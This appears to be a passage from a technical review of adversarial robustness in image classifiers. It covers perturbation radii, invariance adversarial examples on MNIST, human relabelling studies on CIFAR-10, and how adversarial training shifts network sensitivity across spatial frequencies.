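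A defender cannot measure variation across a set of attacks that nobody has specified. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal get around this by assuming that small variation across the known set implies small variation across the larger one. This assumption can hold for a slightly larger radius in the same norm, but it fails in Theorem 2 because ℓ∞ noise of 0.28 can change x0 by at most 0.28, while a shift can replace it with an unrelated value.

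Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position* that a single model is unlikely to withstand all current and future attacks. They argue that a defence should include a way to update the model quickly after someone discovers a new attack, a property they call adversarial resilience. The updated model should resist the new attack without losing accuracy on unaltered images or robustness to earlier attacks. The model should also have some resistance to new attacks before it is updated.

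The proposal makes sense for deployed systems, but such updates are hard to make. Dai and colleagues note that a defender who sees only altered inputs may not know their correct labels, and that an adversary could feed the system misleading examples to corrupt the update. They also warn that models may forget earlier robustness, as happened in retraining experiments by Kamath and colleagues, where training on rotated images lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 44.9% to zero.

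When a new attack appears, a defender can update the model and may also have to reclassify its features. Suppose a feature measures the average red value of a CIFAR-10 image minus the average green value, and averages +0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other. At the usual radii, ℓ∞ noise can change it by at most 0.063, ℓ2 noise by 0.022 and ℓ1 noise by 0.012. Rotations and shifts affect it only by moving some pixels out of the frame and leaving black ones at the edges. Someone who tested only these attacks would call the feature robust. But a recolouring that lowers every red value by 0.15 and raises every green value by 0.15 turns +0.2 into −0.1, and a person would still recognise the object.

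## How the choice of radius changes the classification

Researchers who agree on a norm still have to choose a radius. Enlarging the radius can turn robust features into non-robust ones, but never the reverse. Beyond a certain size, it also lets the adversary change what an image really shows.

### Features lost as the radius grows

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, no feature of an image is robust under ℓ∞ at a radius of 0.5, because an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A feature has only one value on the grey image, so it cannot match both labels. If the two classes are equally common, its worst-case usefulness is zero or less.

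At much smaller radii, accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* compares ℓ∞ radii of 4/255 and 8/255 on five collections of medical images. On tissue slides, an ordinary network reached 88.6% accuracy (averaged over the classes), and a network trained adversarially at 4/255 reached 76.1%. Training at 8/255 lowered accuracy slightly further on all five collections. This is consistent with a few useful features being robust at 4/255 but not at 8/255. The study also trained networks on mislabelled images in which only non-robust features predicted the label, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. These networks were much more accurate than chance at both radii.

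Doubling the radius again, from 8/255 to 16/255, lowers accuracy more. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at both radii with several methods in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. The table shows the results for standard adversarial training with PGD and for TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered images against consistency under attack.

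| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

With PGD, training at the larger radius improved robustness at 16/255 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points, as one would expect if the network had stopped using features that only survive smaller changes. With TRADES, the network trained at 16/255 was less robust than the one trained at the smaller radius, even against changes of 16/255, and lost features cannot explain that. Addepalli and colleagues attribute it to a conflict in the training data. Their example is a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255 but is still labelled "frog" in training.

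### When the true label changes

The definition of a robust feature compares the feature's value on the altered image with the label of the original. This comparison makes sense only if the alteration doesn't change the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when it does. They assume an idealised labelling oracle O, which gives any input its true label, or ⊥ if the input shows nothing recognisable. In practice, a panel of people acts as the oracle.

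Take a classifier f and an input x that it labels correctly. Within a radius ε, f can fail in two ways:

- A sensitivity adversarial example is an altered input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). This is the usual kind of adversarial example, and calling it an error assumes that the true label is still the same.
- An invariance adversarial example is an altered input x′ with f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) is now a different class. The model keeps its answer when it should have changed it.

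The smallest label-changing distance for an input x with label y is

ε\*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }.

If a classifier's prediction stays the same throughout a radius larger than ε\*(x), the classifier must have an invariance adversarial example near x. If the radius is smaller, harmless changes just outside it may still change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 size 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible, so no ℓ2 radius includes the noise and excludes the pineapple. A distance that always ranked images correctly would avoid the problem, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

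### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a label can change within radii that researchers had used. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that robust MNIST networks were more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

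Their automated ℓ∞ attack does not use any network:

1. Take training digits from other classes, then rotate, shift, shear and resize them by amounts that should not change their labels.
2. Find the transformed digit closest to the original image, among target classes that tend to work well. For a 1, the targets are 4 and 7.
3. Move each pixel of the original towards that digit by up to ε.

An ℓ0 version, which limits the number of changed pixels, copies only the groups of pixels that matter for the new label. Its successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also made examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

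Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Change | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figures for the automated attack understate what an adversary could do. At a radius of 0.4, the attack can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, so a newly drawn stroke stays fainter than the remains of an old one. A person editing the image by hand can choose changes that suit the particular digit. The true share of MNIST digits whose label can change within 0.4 is probably at least as high as the 88% for handmade examples.

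The next table compares each network's ordinary robust accuracy with how often it gave the new label to images that people had relabelled. ABS and Binary ABS, models by Schott and colleagues, classify a digit by how well they can generate it.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% |
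| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ∞-trained, 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

At a radius of 0.3, the two most robust networks never switched to the new label that people chose. Binary ABS rounds each pixel to black or white, so it erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 that a person can read.

These percentages come from only about 20 relabelled images at 0.3 and 40 at 0.4, and even the ordinary network misclassified about two thirds of the images at 0.3 and half at 0.4. However, Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, with agreement between the network and people falling as the radius grew. The effect extended beyond the training radius, as a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on invariance examples of size 0.3 and 0.4. Robustness to standard adversarial examples, in contrast, barely carries over to larger radii. The network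 trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

Ordinary networks can also be insensitive to large changes. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images by an ℓ2 distance of about 16, 32 times the usual radius, while trying to preserve a network's answer. The network still gave the original label every time, with almost total confidence, but a second network recognised only 48.5% of the images. In a pilot with five people, they also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. The altered images look like coloured noise, so an oracle would often answer ⊥ instead of naming a new class. Most of them are therefore probably not invariance adversarial examples in the strict sense.

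### An 87% guarantee

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a published MNIST network that had been proven at least 87% accurate under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it counts an answer as right if it matches the original label.

On the 100 automated examples of size 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. It matched the people's labels much less often, 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 63% according to its results. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched the people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

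The higher of the two figures for the automated examples fits the rest of the data better. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so they kept the original label on 63% and 12%. The network therefore seems to have kept its original answer on nearly every image, and was right only when people had also kept the original label.

For the relabelled digits, the radius of 0.4 was larger than ε\*(x). A network with 100% robust accuracy at 0.4 would have to misclassify all of them.

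### Overly robust features

Adversarial training at an excessive radius can still produce a network that does well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that datasets must contain overly robust features, which predict the recorded labels and survive changes large enough to alter the true ones. They constructed a simple distribution with such a feature. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 2 coordinates:

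- x1 = z/2.
- x2 = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x3, …, x(d+2) are independent and normally distributed, with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle, O(x) = sign(x1), depends only on the first coordinate. An ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5 cannot alter the true label, but a larger one can.

The constant k describes how varied the inputs are. In the world at large, k is big, so everything except x1 is nearly unrelated to the label. People who collect a dataset tend to leave out odd cases, which corresponds to lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. They also record the wrong label with a small probability δ. The table uses k = 100 for the world at large, α = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000.

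| Feature | Usefulness in the world at large | Usefulness in the dataset | ℓ∞ robustness radius in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Sign of x2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Sum of x3 to x10,002 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.0098 |

A classifier that uses only the sign of x2 is right on 94.5% of the dataset. Since x2 is always +1 or −1, noise of up to 0.99 cannot change its sign, so the classifier has the same accuracy under attack. (Tramèr and colleagues give the accuracy as more than 1 − α/2, or 95%, which leaves out the recording errors.) But an adversary with a budget of 0.99 can also reverse x1, and with it the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. The adversary can therefore make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input.

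At a radius of 0.6, the definition by Ilyas and colleagues makes x2 robust and x1 non-robust, even though x1 determines what the input is and x2 matches the label only because of how people collected the data. This follows from the definition as written. When the adversary reverses x1, x1 correctly indicates the new class, but the definition compares it with the old label and counts the mismatch as a failure. If the oracle relabelled each altered input, the sign of x1 would be right at every radius, and x2 would become non-robust as soon as the radius passed 0.5. Calling x2 "robust" therefore means only that its value is hard to change, not that it tracks the class.

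Tramèr and colleagues also state that the most accurate classifier for this dataset is vulnerable to tiny perturbations because it uses the weak coordinates. This contradicts their own definitions. The recording errors are random, so once x1 is known, the other coordinates add no information about the recorded label. The most accurate classifier therefore uses only the sign of x1, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.5. The mistake does not affect their result about x2.

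The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image may be an example. Across all the ways of writing digits, this count should be a weak predictor of whether a digit is an 8. In MNIST, where the digits are centred and have similar proportions, Tramèr and colleagues describe it as fairly predictive of an 8 and robust to ℓ∞ noise of 0.4.

More varied training data should weaken such features. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before adding noise, the networks agreed with people more often on invariance examples, but the ones trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

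Overly robust features also limit what we can learn from the distances between dataset images. In MNIST, the closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞, so by a theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, some classifier is perfectly accurate on them under any change of up to about 0.37. But people relabelled about a quarter of the handmade MNIST examples at a radius of only 0.3. The images in MNIST are far apart partly because the dataset leaves out the ambiguous and altered digits that lie between them. The theorem's classifier would misclassify those digits even though it would be perfectly robust by the usual measure.

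### Photographs at the standard radii

MNIST's radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For photographs, the radii known to change labels used to be larger than 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Addepalli and colleagues treat perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, those of 16/255 as a mix of harmless and label-changing, and those of 32/255 as often label-changing. They made these judgements by looking at examples, without a panel of labellers.

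*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested the 8/255 standard on people. The paper's best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, so attacks fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 altered images. The people also labelled the originals, and were about 25 percentage points more accurate on them.

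Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. About 39% of these were "deceptive", meaning that most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the others, the original object was no longer clear.

In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, the deceptive images are evidence that ε\*(x) is below 8/255 for nearly 3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. For many of the other invalid images, the oracle's label would be closer to ⊥. The deceptive images are not invariance adversarial examples for this network, because its predictions changed along with people's labels. The benchmark still counted those predictions as errors, so a network that kept the original labels would have scored higher even though its predictions didn't match what people saw.

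Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming people would correctly classify every image the network did. This is close to the limit they predicted for ever larger networks and datasets.

The count of 727 could be too high or too low. The study used few labellers, they knew its purpose, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even without an attack. But the attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might change the labels of more images, including some of the 7,371 that nobody checked.

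How an attack looks also depends on the network under attack. Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to make an image look like the target class, while attacks on ordinary networks look more like noise. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a related difference on CIFAR-10. For each image, they computed a series of perturbations that change the network's prediction, each at right angles to all the earlier ones and usually a little larger. The perturbations became noticeable at about the 20th for an adversarially trained network, and only after the 50th for an ordinary one. Harmless-looking attacks on an ordinary network do not prove that a radius is safe, because the perturbation set is the same for both networks and may contain label-changing images that only an attack on a robust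 network would find.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, concludes that attacks within 8/255 on his own model often change what people see, as well as what the model predicts. The model combines predictions from several of its layers and from copies of the image at several resolutions. In defending it against a published attack, Fort found that a programming error had let the attack exceed the permitted radius by up to a factor of 20. He then ran attacks that stayed within 8/255 and showed two successful results to a lecture audience, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people saw a road in the altered image of a house, and a mountain in the altered image of the sea.

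The critics admitted the error and corrected their attack. The new attack, described in the revised version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), reduced the model's accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They used the publicly available version of the model, and Fort reports more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger one. Some of their perturbations resembled the new class, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not. Fort's two pictures show that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, but not that this explains most of his model's errors. The larger sample collected by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that such cases are a minority even for a very robust network.

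People can also notice a perturbation without changing their minds about the object. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people correctly identified altered images more than 80% of the time at a radius of 8/255. Such visible changes are a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but people would still label a noisy picture of a horse as a horse. A radius chosen to keep changes invisible will usually be smaller than one chosen to preserve labels.

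No single radius can match ε\*(x) for every image. Addepalli and colleagues noticed that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, as expected if a faint outline takes less to erase. To account for this, their method trains the network to resist large perturbations that leave the image looking much the same, but lets the network's answer shift partway when an attack makes the image resemble another class. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 50.9% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 49.9% for the best earlier method they tested. At 16/255, against attacks chosen because they rarely change the true label, the figures were 29.6% and 27.2%.

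## Which image frequencies adversarial training makes robust

A norm and a radius determine which features are robust, but not what those features look like. People often describe robust features as coarse, like the outline of a horse, and non-robust features as fine, like a faint texture in its coat. Spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image, makes this description precise. A sky that darkens slowly from top to bottom has a low frequency, and the weave of a cloth has a high one. If robust features always had low frequencies, researchers could classify features by frequency without running any attacks.

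### Splitting an image into waves

The discrete cosine transform expresses a row of N pixel values, x₀ to x_(N−1), as a sum of N cosine waves. The coefficient of wave k is

g_k = λ_k · Σ x_n · cos( (2n + 1)kπ / 2N ),

where the sum runs over all N pixels, λ₀ is √(1/N) and every other λ_k is √(2/N). Wave 0 is flat, so its coefficient depends only on the average brightness. The larger k is, the more often the wave rises and falls. Two rows of four pixels have these coefficients:

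| Pixel values | Wave 0 | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.36 |

The smooth row consists almost entirely of waves 0 and 1. The striped row has the same average brightness but contains much more of wave 3. For a whole image, the transform runs along the rows and then along the columns, which gives one coefficient for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency.

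The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude, which measures its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. If the image shifts sideways and the pixels that leave one edge return at the other, the phases change but the amplitudes stay the same.

In both rows of the table, the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values. This is true of every image because the cosine transform is orthonormal, so it changes the coordinates but preserves ℓ2 length, as a rotation does. A suitably scaled Fourier transform has the same property. Engineers call the sum of squares the energy.

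### One ℓ2 budget for every frequency

An adversary who may change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5 may change its frequency coefficients by the same distance, at whichever frequencies most mislead the classifier. A change of a given size uses the same amount of this budget at every frequency, but photographs have far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones.

Under an ℓ2 threat model, features are fragile along directions in which the data vary little, so high-frequency coefficients tend to be less robust than low-frequency ones. If a low-frequency coefficient has a standard deviation of 5 across a dataset and a high-frequency one has a standard deviation of 0.1, the adversary can lower the usefulness of the first by 0.1 and that of the second by 5. A feature with unit variance has a usefulness of at most 1, so the high-frequency coefficient is non-robust however well it predicts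 the label.

This argument considers one coefficient at a time, but a feature can combine many. Suppose a low-frequency coefficient averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, and each of 400 high-frequency coefficients averages +0.1 for the first class and −0.1 for the second. The low-frequency coefficient has an ℓ2 robustness radius of 2, and each high-frequency one has a radius of 0.1. But the sum of the 400 high-frequency coefficients averages ±40, and an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε shifts it by at most ε·√400 = 20ε, so its robustness radius is also 2. At ε = 0.5, both features keep three quarters of their usefulness.

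In general, suppose the coefficients in some range of frequencies have class signals m₁, m₂ and so on, where a class signal is the size of these opposite averages. The most robust linear feature in that range weights each coefficient by its signal, and its ℓ2 robustness radius is

√( m₁² + m₂² + … ).

Many weak signals can together be as robust as one strong signal, because only the total matters. Images can also hold more signals at high frequencies than at low ones. Of the 1,024 coefficients in one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, only 64 are in the lowest quarter of frequencies both horizontally and vertically.

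Much of the low-frequency energy in photographs comes from differences within a class, such as lighting, which do not help predict the label. We therefore cannot infer how class signals are distributed across frequencies from how energy is distributed.

### Why ℓ∞ behaves differently

An orthonormal transform does not preserve the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ adversary can change a linear feature by at most ε times the sum of the absolute pixel weights. For a 32-by-32 grey image, this sum is 32 for a flat pattern of ℓ2 length 1, and about 29 for a cosine wave of the same length running straight across the image, at almost any frequency. With a class signal of 2, the ℓ∞ robustness radius is therefore 0.063 for the flat pattern and about 0.069 for the wave.

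When a feature combines many waves, its ℓ∞ radius also depends on how they overlap. The weights of the 400-coefficient sum have an ℓ2 length of 20. If they are spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels, their absolute values sum to 640, and the radius is 40/640 = 0.063. If the waves cancel everywhere except in a quarter of the image, this sum falls to 320 and the radius doubles to 0.125. An ℓ∞ adversary therefore does less damage to a feature that uses a small part of the image, even if the frequencies are the same.

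ℓ∞ attacks also make frequencies harder to measure. At each step, PGD moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Taking the sign turns a smooth wave into a square wave, which has about 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at three times, five times and higher odd multiples of it. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that an ℓ∞ attack meant to use only low frequencies therefore also contains some high ones.

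*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures the gradient of the loss before any sign step. Transforming the pixel gradient into the frequency domain shows how steeply the loss changes with each frequency coefficient. An image is x = Ag, where g holds its frequency coefficients and A is the inverse transform. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to g is Aᵀ times the gradient with respect to the pixels. If A is orthonormal, Aᵀ equals A⁻¹, which is the original transform. For the Fourier transform, whose coefficients are complex, the conjugate transpose replaces Aᵀ.

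Krishnamachari and colleagues then calculate what share of the squared gradient falls in each range of frequencies. Because the shares always add up to 1, they show which frequencies affect a network most but not how large the effect is, so a robust network and a fragile one can have the same shares.

### Fourier heat maps

High-frequency features can be useful even when people can barely see them. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after removing most of the low frequencies. The remaining images were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled the pixel values, but accuracy was above 50%, compared with 76% for an ordinary network on full images. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was above 30%.

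To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps:

1. Choose a frequency and build a wave pattern that contains only that frequency, with an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by a fixed size, and add it to or subtract it from each test image at random, treating each colour channel separately.
3. Measure the network's error rate on the altered images, and colour one cell of the map accordingly.
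4. Repeat for every frequency.

On CIFAR-10, the patterns had an ℓ2 size of 4, eight times the usual radius. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. Training on images with random Gaussian noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, had a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

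A frequency may contain non-robust features even if a network makes few errors at that frequency in a heat map. The heat map shows the average effect of a fixed pattern, but robust features are defined by the worst case, in which an adversary can combine frequencies and choose a different pattern for each image.

Yin and colleagues also found that PGD perturbations against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network spread their energy over all frequencies, so they contained a much larger share of high frequencies than photographs do. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network had mostly low frequencies, as photographs do. The ordinary network was also fragile at most other frequencies, so filtering out the high ones would not necessarily protect it. Yin and colleagues say this is why defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed.

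### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

If adversarial training makes a network depend more on low frequencies, corruptions that alter those frequencies should reduce its accuracy more. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. For the network in the last column, a filter removed high frequencies from the input.

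| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.0% |

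Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise, blur or pixelation, which mainly affect high frequencies, but reduced it on images with fog or lower contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. A low-pass filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses without any adversarial training, which supports the explanation that the pattern depends on frequency.

The evidence that adversarial training makes networks less robust is clearer for fog than for contrast changes. Yin and colleagues cite a drop in accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% under the most severe contrast change, from earlier experiments by Ford and colleagues. Some publications mistakenly give these figures for fog. But in Yin and colleagues' own tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy under contrast changes by only 5.3 points, less than the 9 points by which it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Fog lowered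 the ordinary network's accuracy by 6.3 points and the adversarially trained network's by 14.6.

The effect is stronger on larger images. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on moderately corrupted images. For one network, they used no adversarial training but added a penalty that made it sensitive mainly to low frequencies.

| Training | Unaltered | Fog | Contrast | JPEG compression |
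|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 3 | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 79.0% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 75.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on unaltered images, but by about 31 points under fog and 22 under contrast changes. But the network with the low-frequency penalty did slightly better than the ordinary network on both corruptions, so sensitivity to low frequencies does not by itself make a network fail in fog.

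Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness, which shrinks every wave in the image except the flat one by the same factor. It counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A network trained to ignore small perturbations may also ignore real patterns when they are faint enough. This could explain the results for contrast, and perhaps for fog, which also makes objects fainter. Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments.

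Yin and colleagues ran another test that went against a simple frequency account. They created random "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns in the heat map but less accurate in fog at every strength:

| Strength of fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
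| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because images have more content at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that the noise matched only the average strength of each wave, not the phases, which determine how the waves line up to form banks of fog. Two perturbations with the same frequency strengths can therefore look different and affect different features.

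A network can also resist both kinds of corruption. Yin and colleagues trained an otherwise ordinary network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing the brightness and contrast transformations from the mixture. The network still reached 94.6% accuracy in fog, 95.3% under contrast changes and 86.1% on average.

### Why CIFAR-10 is misleading

Many of the results linking adversarial training to low frequencies come from CIFAR-10. For example, in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of the Fourier coefficients in the test images. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%.

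Maiya and colleagues repeated several such analyses on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected each network's output. On CIFAR-10, these were high after ordinary training and low after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, they were low to middle even after ordinary training, and adversarial training narrowed the range further. This difference between datasets remained when they used another type of network, shrank the images or switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 attacks.

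A further experiment used attacks restricted to a single frequency. The attack transforms the gradient into frequency coefficients, sets those outside the chosen frequency to zero, transforms the result back into pixels and takes a PGD step. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary network, while low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, attacks at the same frequencies worked best against both networks, and adversarial training improved robustness across the whole frequency range.

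In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues removed frequencies from the training images at random and tested the resulting networks on complete images. Removing 90% of the lowest of four frequency bands reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 must therefore contain plenty of class signal at higher frequencies, and the robustness radius formula shows how weak signals of this kind can add up when there are many of them. The experiment probably understates how much networks need low frequencies, because the removal was random and a network could still learn from each frequency in some images. Removing most of the highest band made little difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

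Filtering the test images instead of the training images gives similar evidence. Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only low frequencies, up to 5 cycles per image for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Complete images | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.9% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 81.6% | 67.5% |
| 25 ImageNet classes, ordinary | 84.6% | 54.2% |
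| 25 ImageNet classes, adversarial | 81.8% | 54.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the network much less dependent on high frequencies. On the ImageNet classes, the adversarially trained and ordinary networks lost about the same amount of accuracy. Judged by their gradients, however, adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset Krishnamachari and colleagues studied. Ordinary networks were also most sensitive to low frequencies on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

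The datasets therefore differ mainly in which frequencies a network becomes sensitive to under ordinary training. Adversarial training usually leaves a network sensitive to low frequencies, but it has to shift the network away from high frequencies only on some datasets. The gradients measure how much small changes to an image affect the loss, while the filtered images test whether the network can classify without certain frequencies. A network may need a high-frequency detail to classify an image correctly even if small changes to that detail have little effect on its loss.

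### Training against selected frequencies

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against attacks limited to one frequency or one band of frequencies. Each network became robust to attacks at the frequencies used in its training. Networks trained against middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly wide range of frequencies, while those trained against low frequencies resisted attacks over a narrower range.

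Maiya and colleagues' success with low-frequency attacks is compatible with the fog-noise result from Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. The network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog noise did become more robust to low-frequency patterns, but it failed on real fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

The most informative of these experiments varied how much of the training perturbation came from low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger low-frequency share improved robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered images, although robustness on ImageNet fell sharply when the share reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply. A CIFAR-10 network trained almost entirely against low-frequency changes remains vulnerable to high-frequency changes, and many of the features it uses are at high frequencies.

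The drop in accuracy on the larger datasets would be expected if many of their useful features have low frequencies but are not robust to the attack. "Low-frequency" and "robust" are therefore not interchangeable. If every low-frequency feature were robust, a network trained against low-frequency attacks could keep using all of them.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which analyze an image in small overlapping patches. Vision transformers divide the image into a grid of patches and compare them with one another. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, studied both types on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They attacked each image, removed its high frequencies, then restored them step by step while measuring accuracy.

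For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% as higher frequencies were restored, then fell to zero. With only the lowest frequencies present, the networks classified attacked images as accurately as unaltered ones, so the attack must have worked through middle and high frequencies. Vision transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones at low frequencies. Adversarially trained convolutional networks behaved more like the transformers, and changes at low and middle frequencies caused much of their loss in accuracy.

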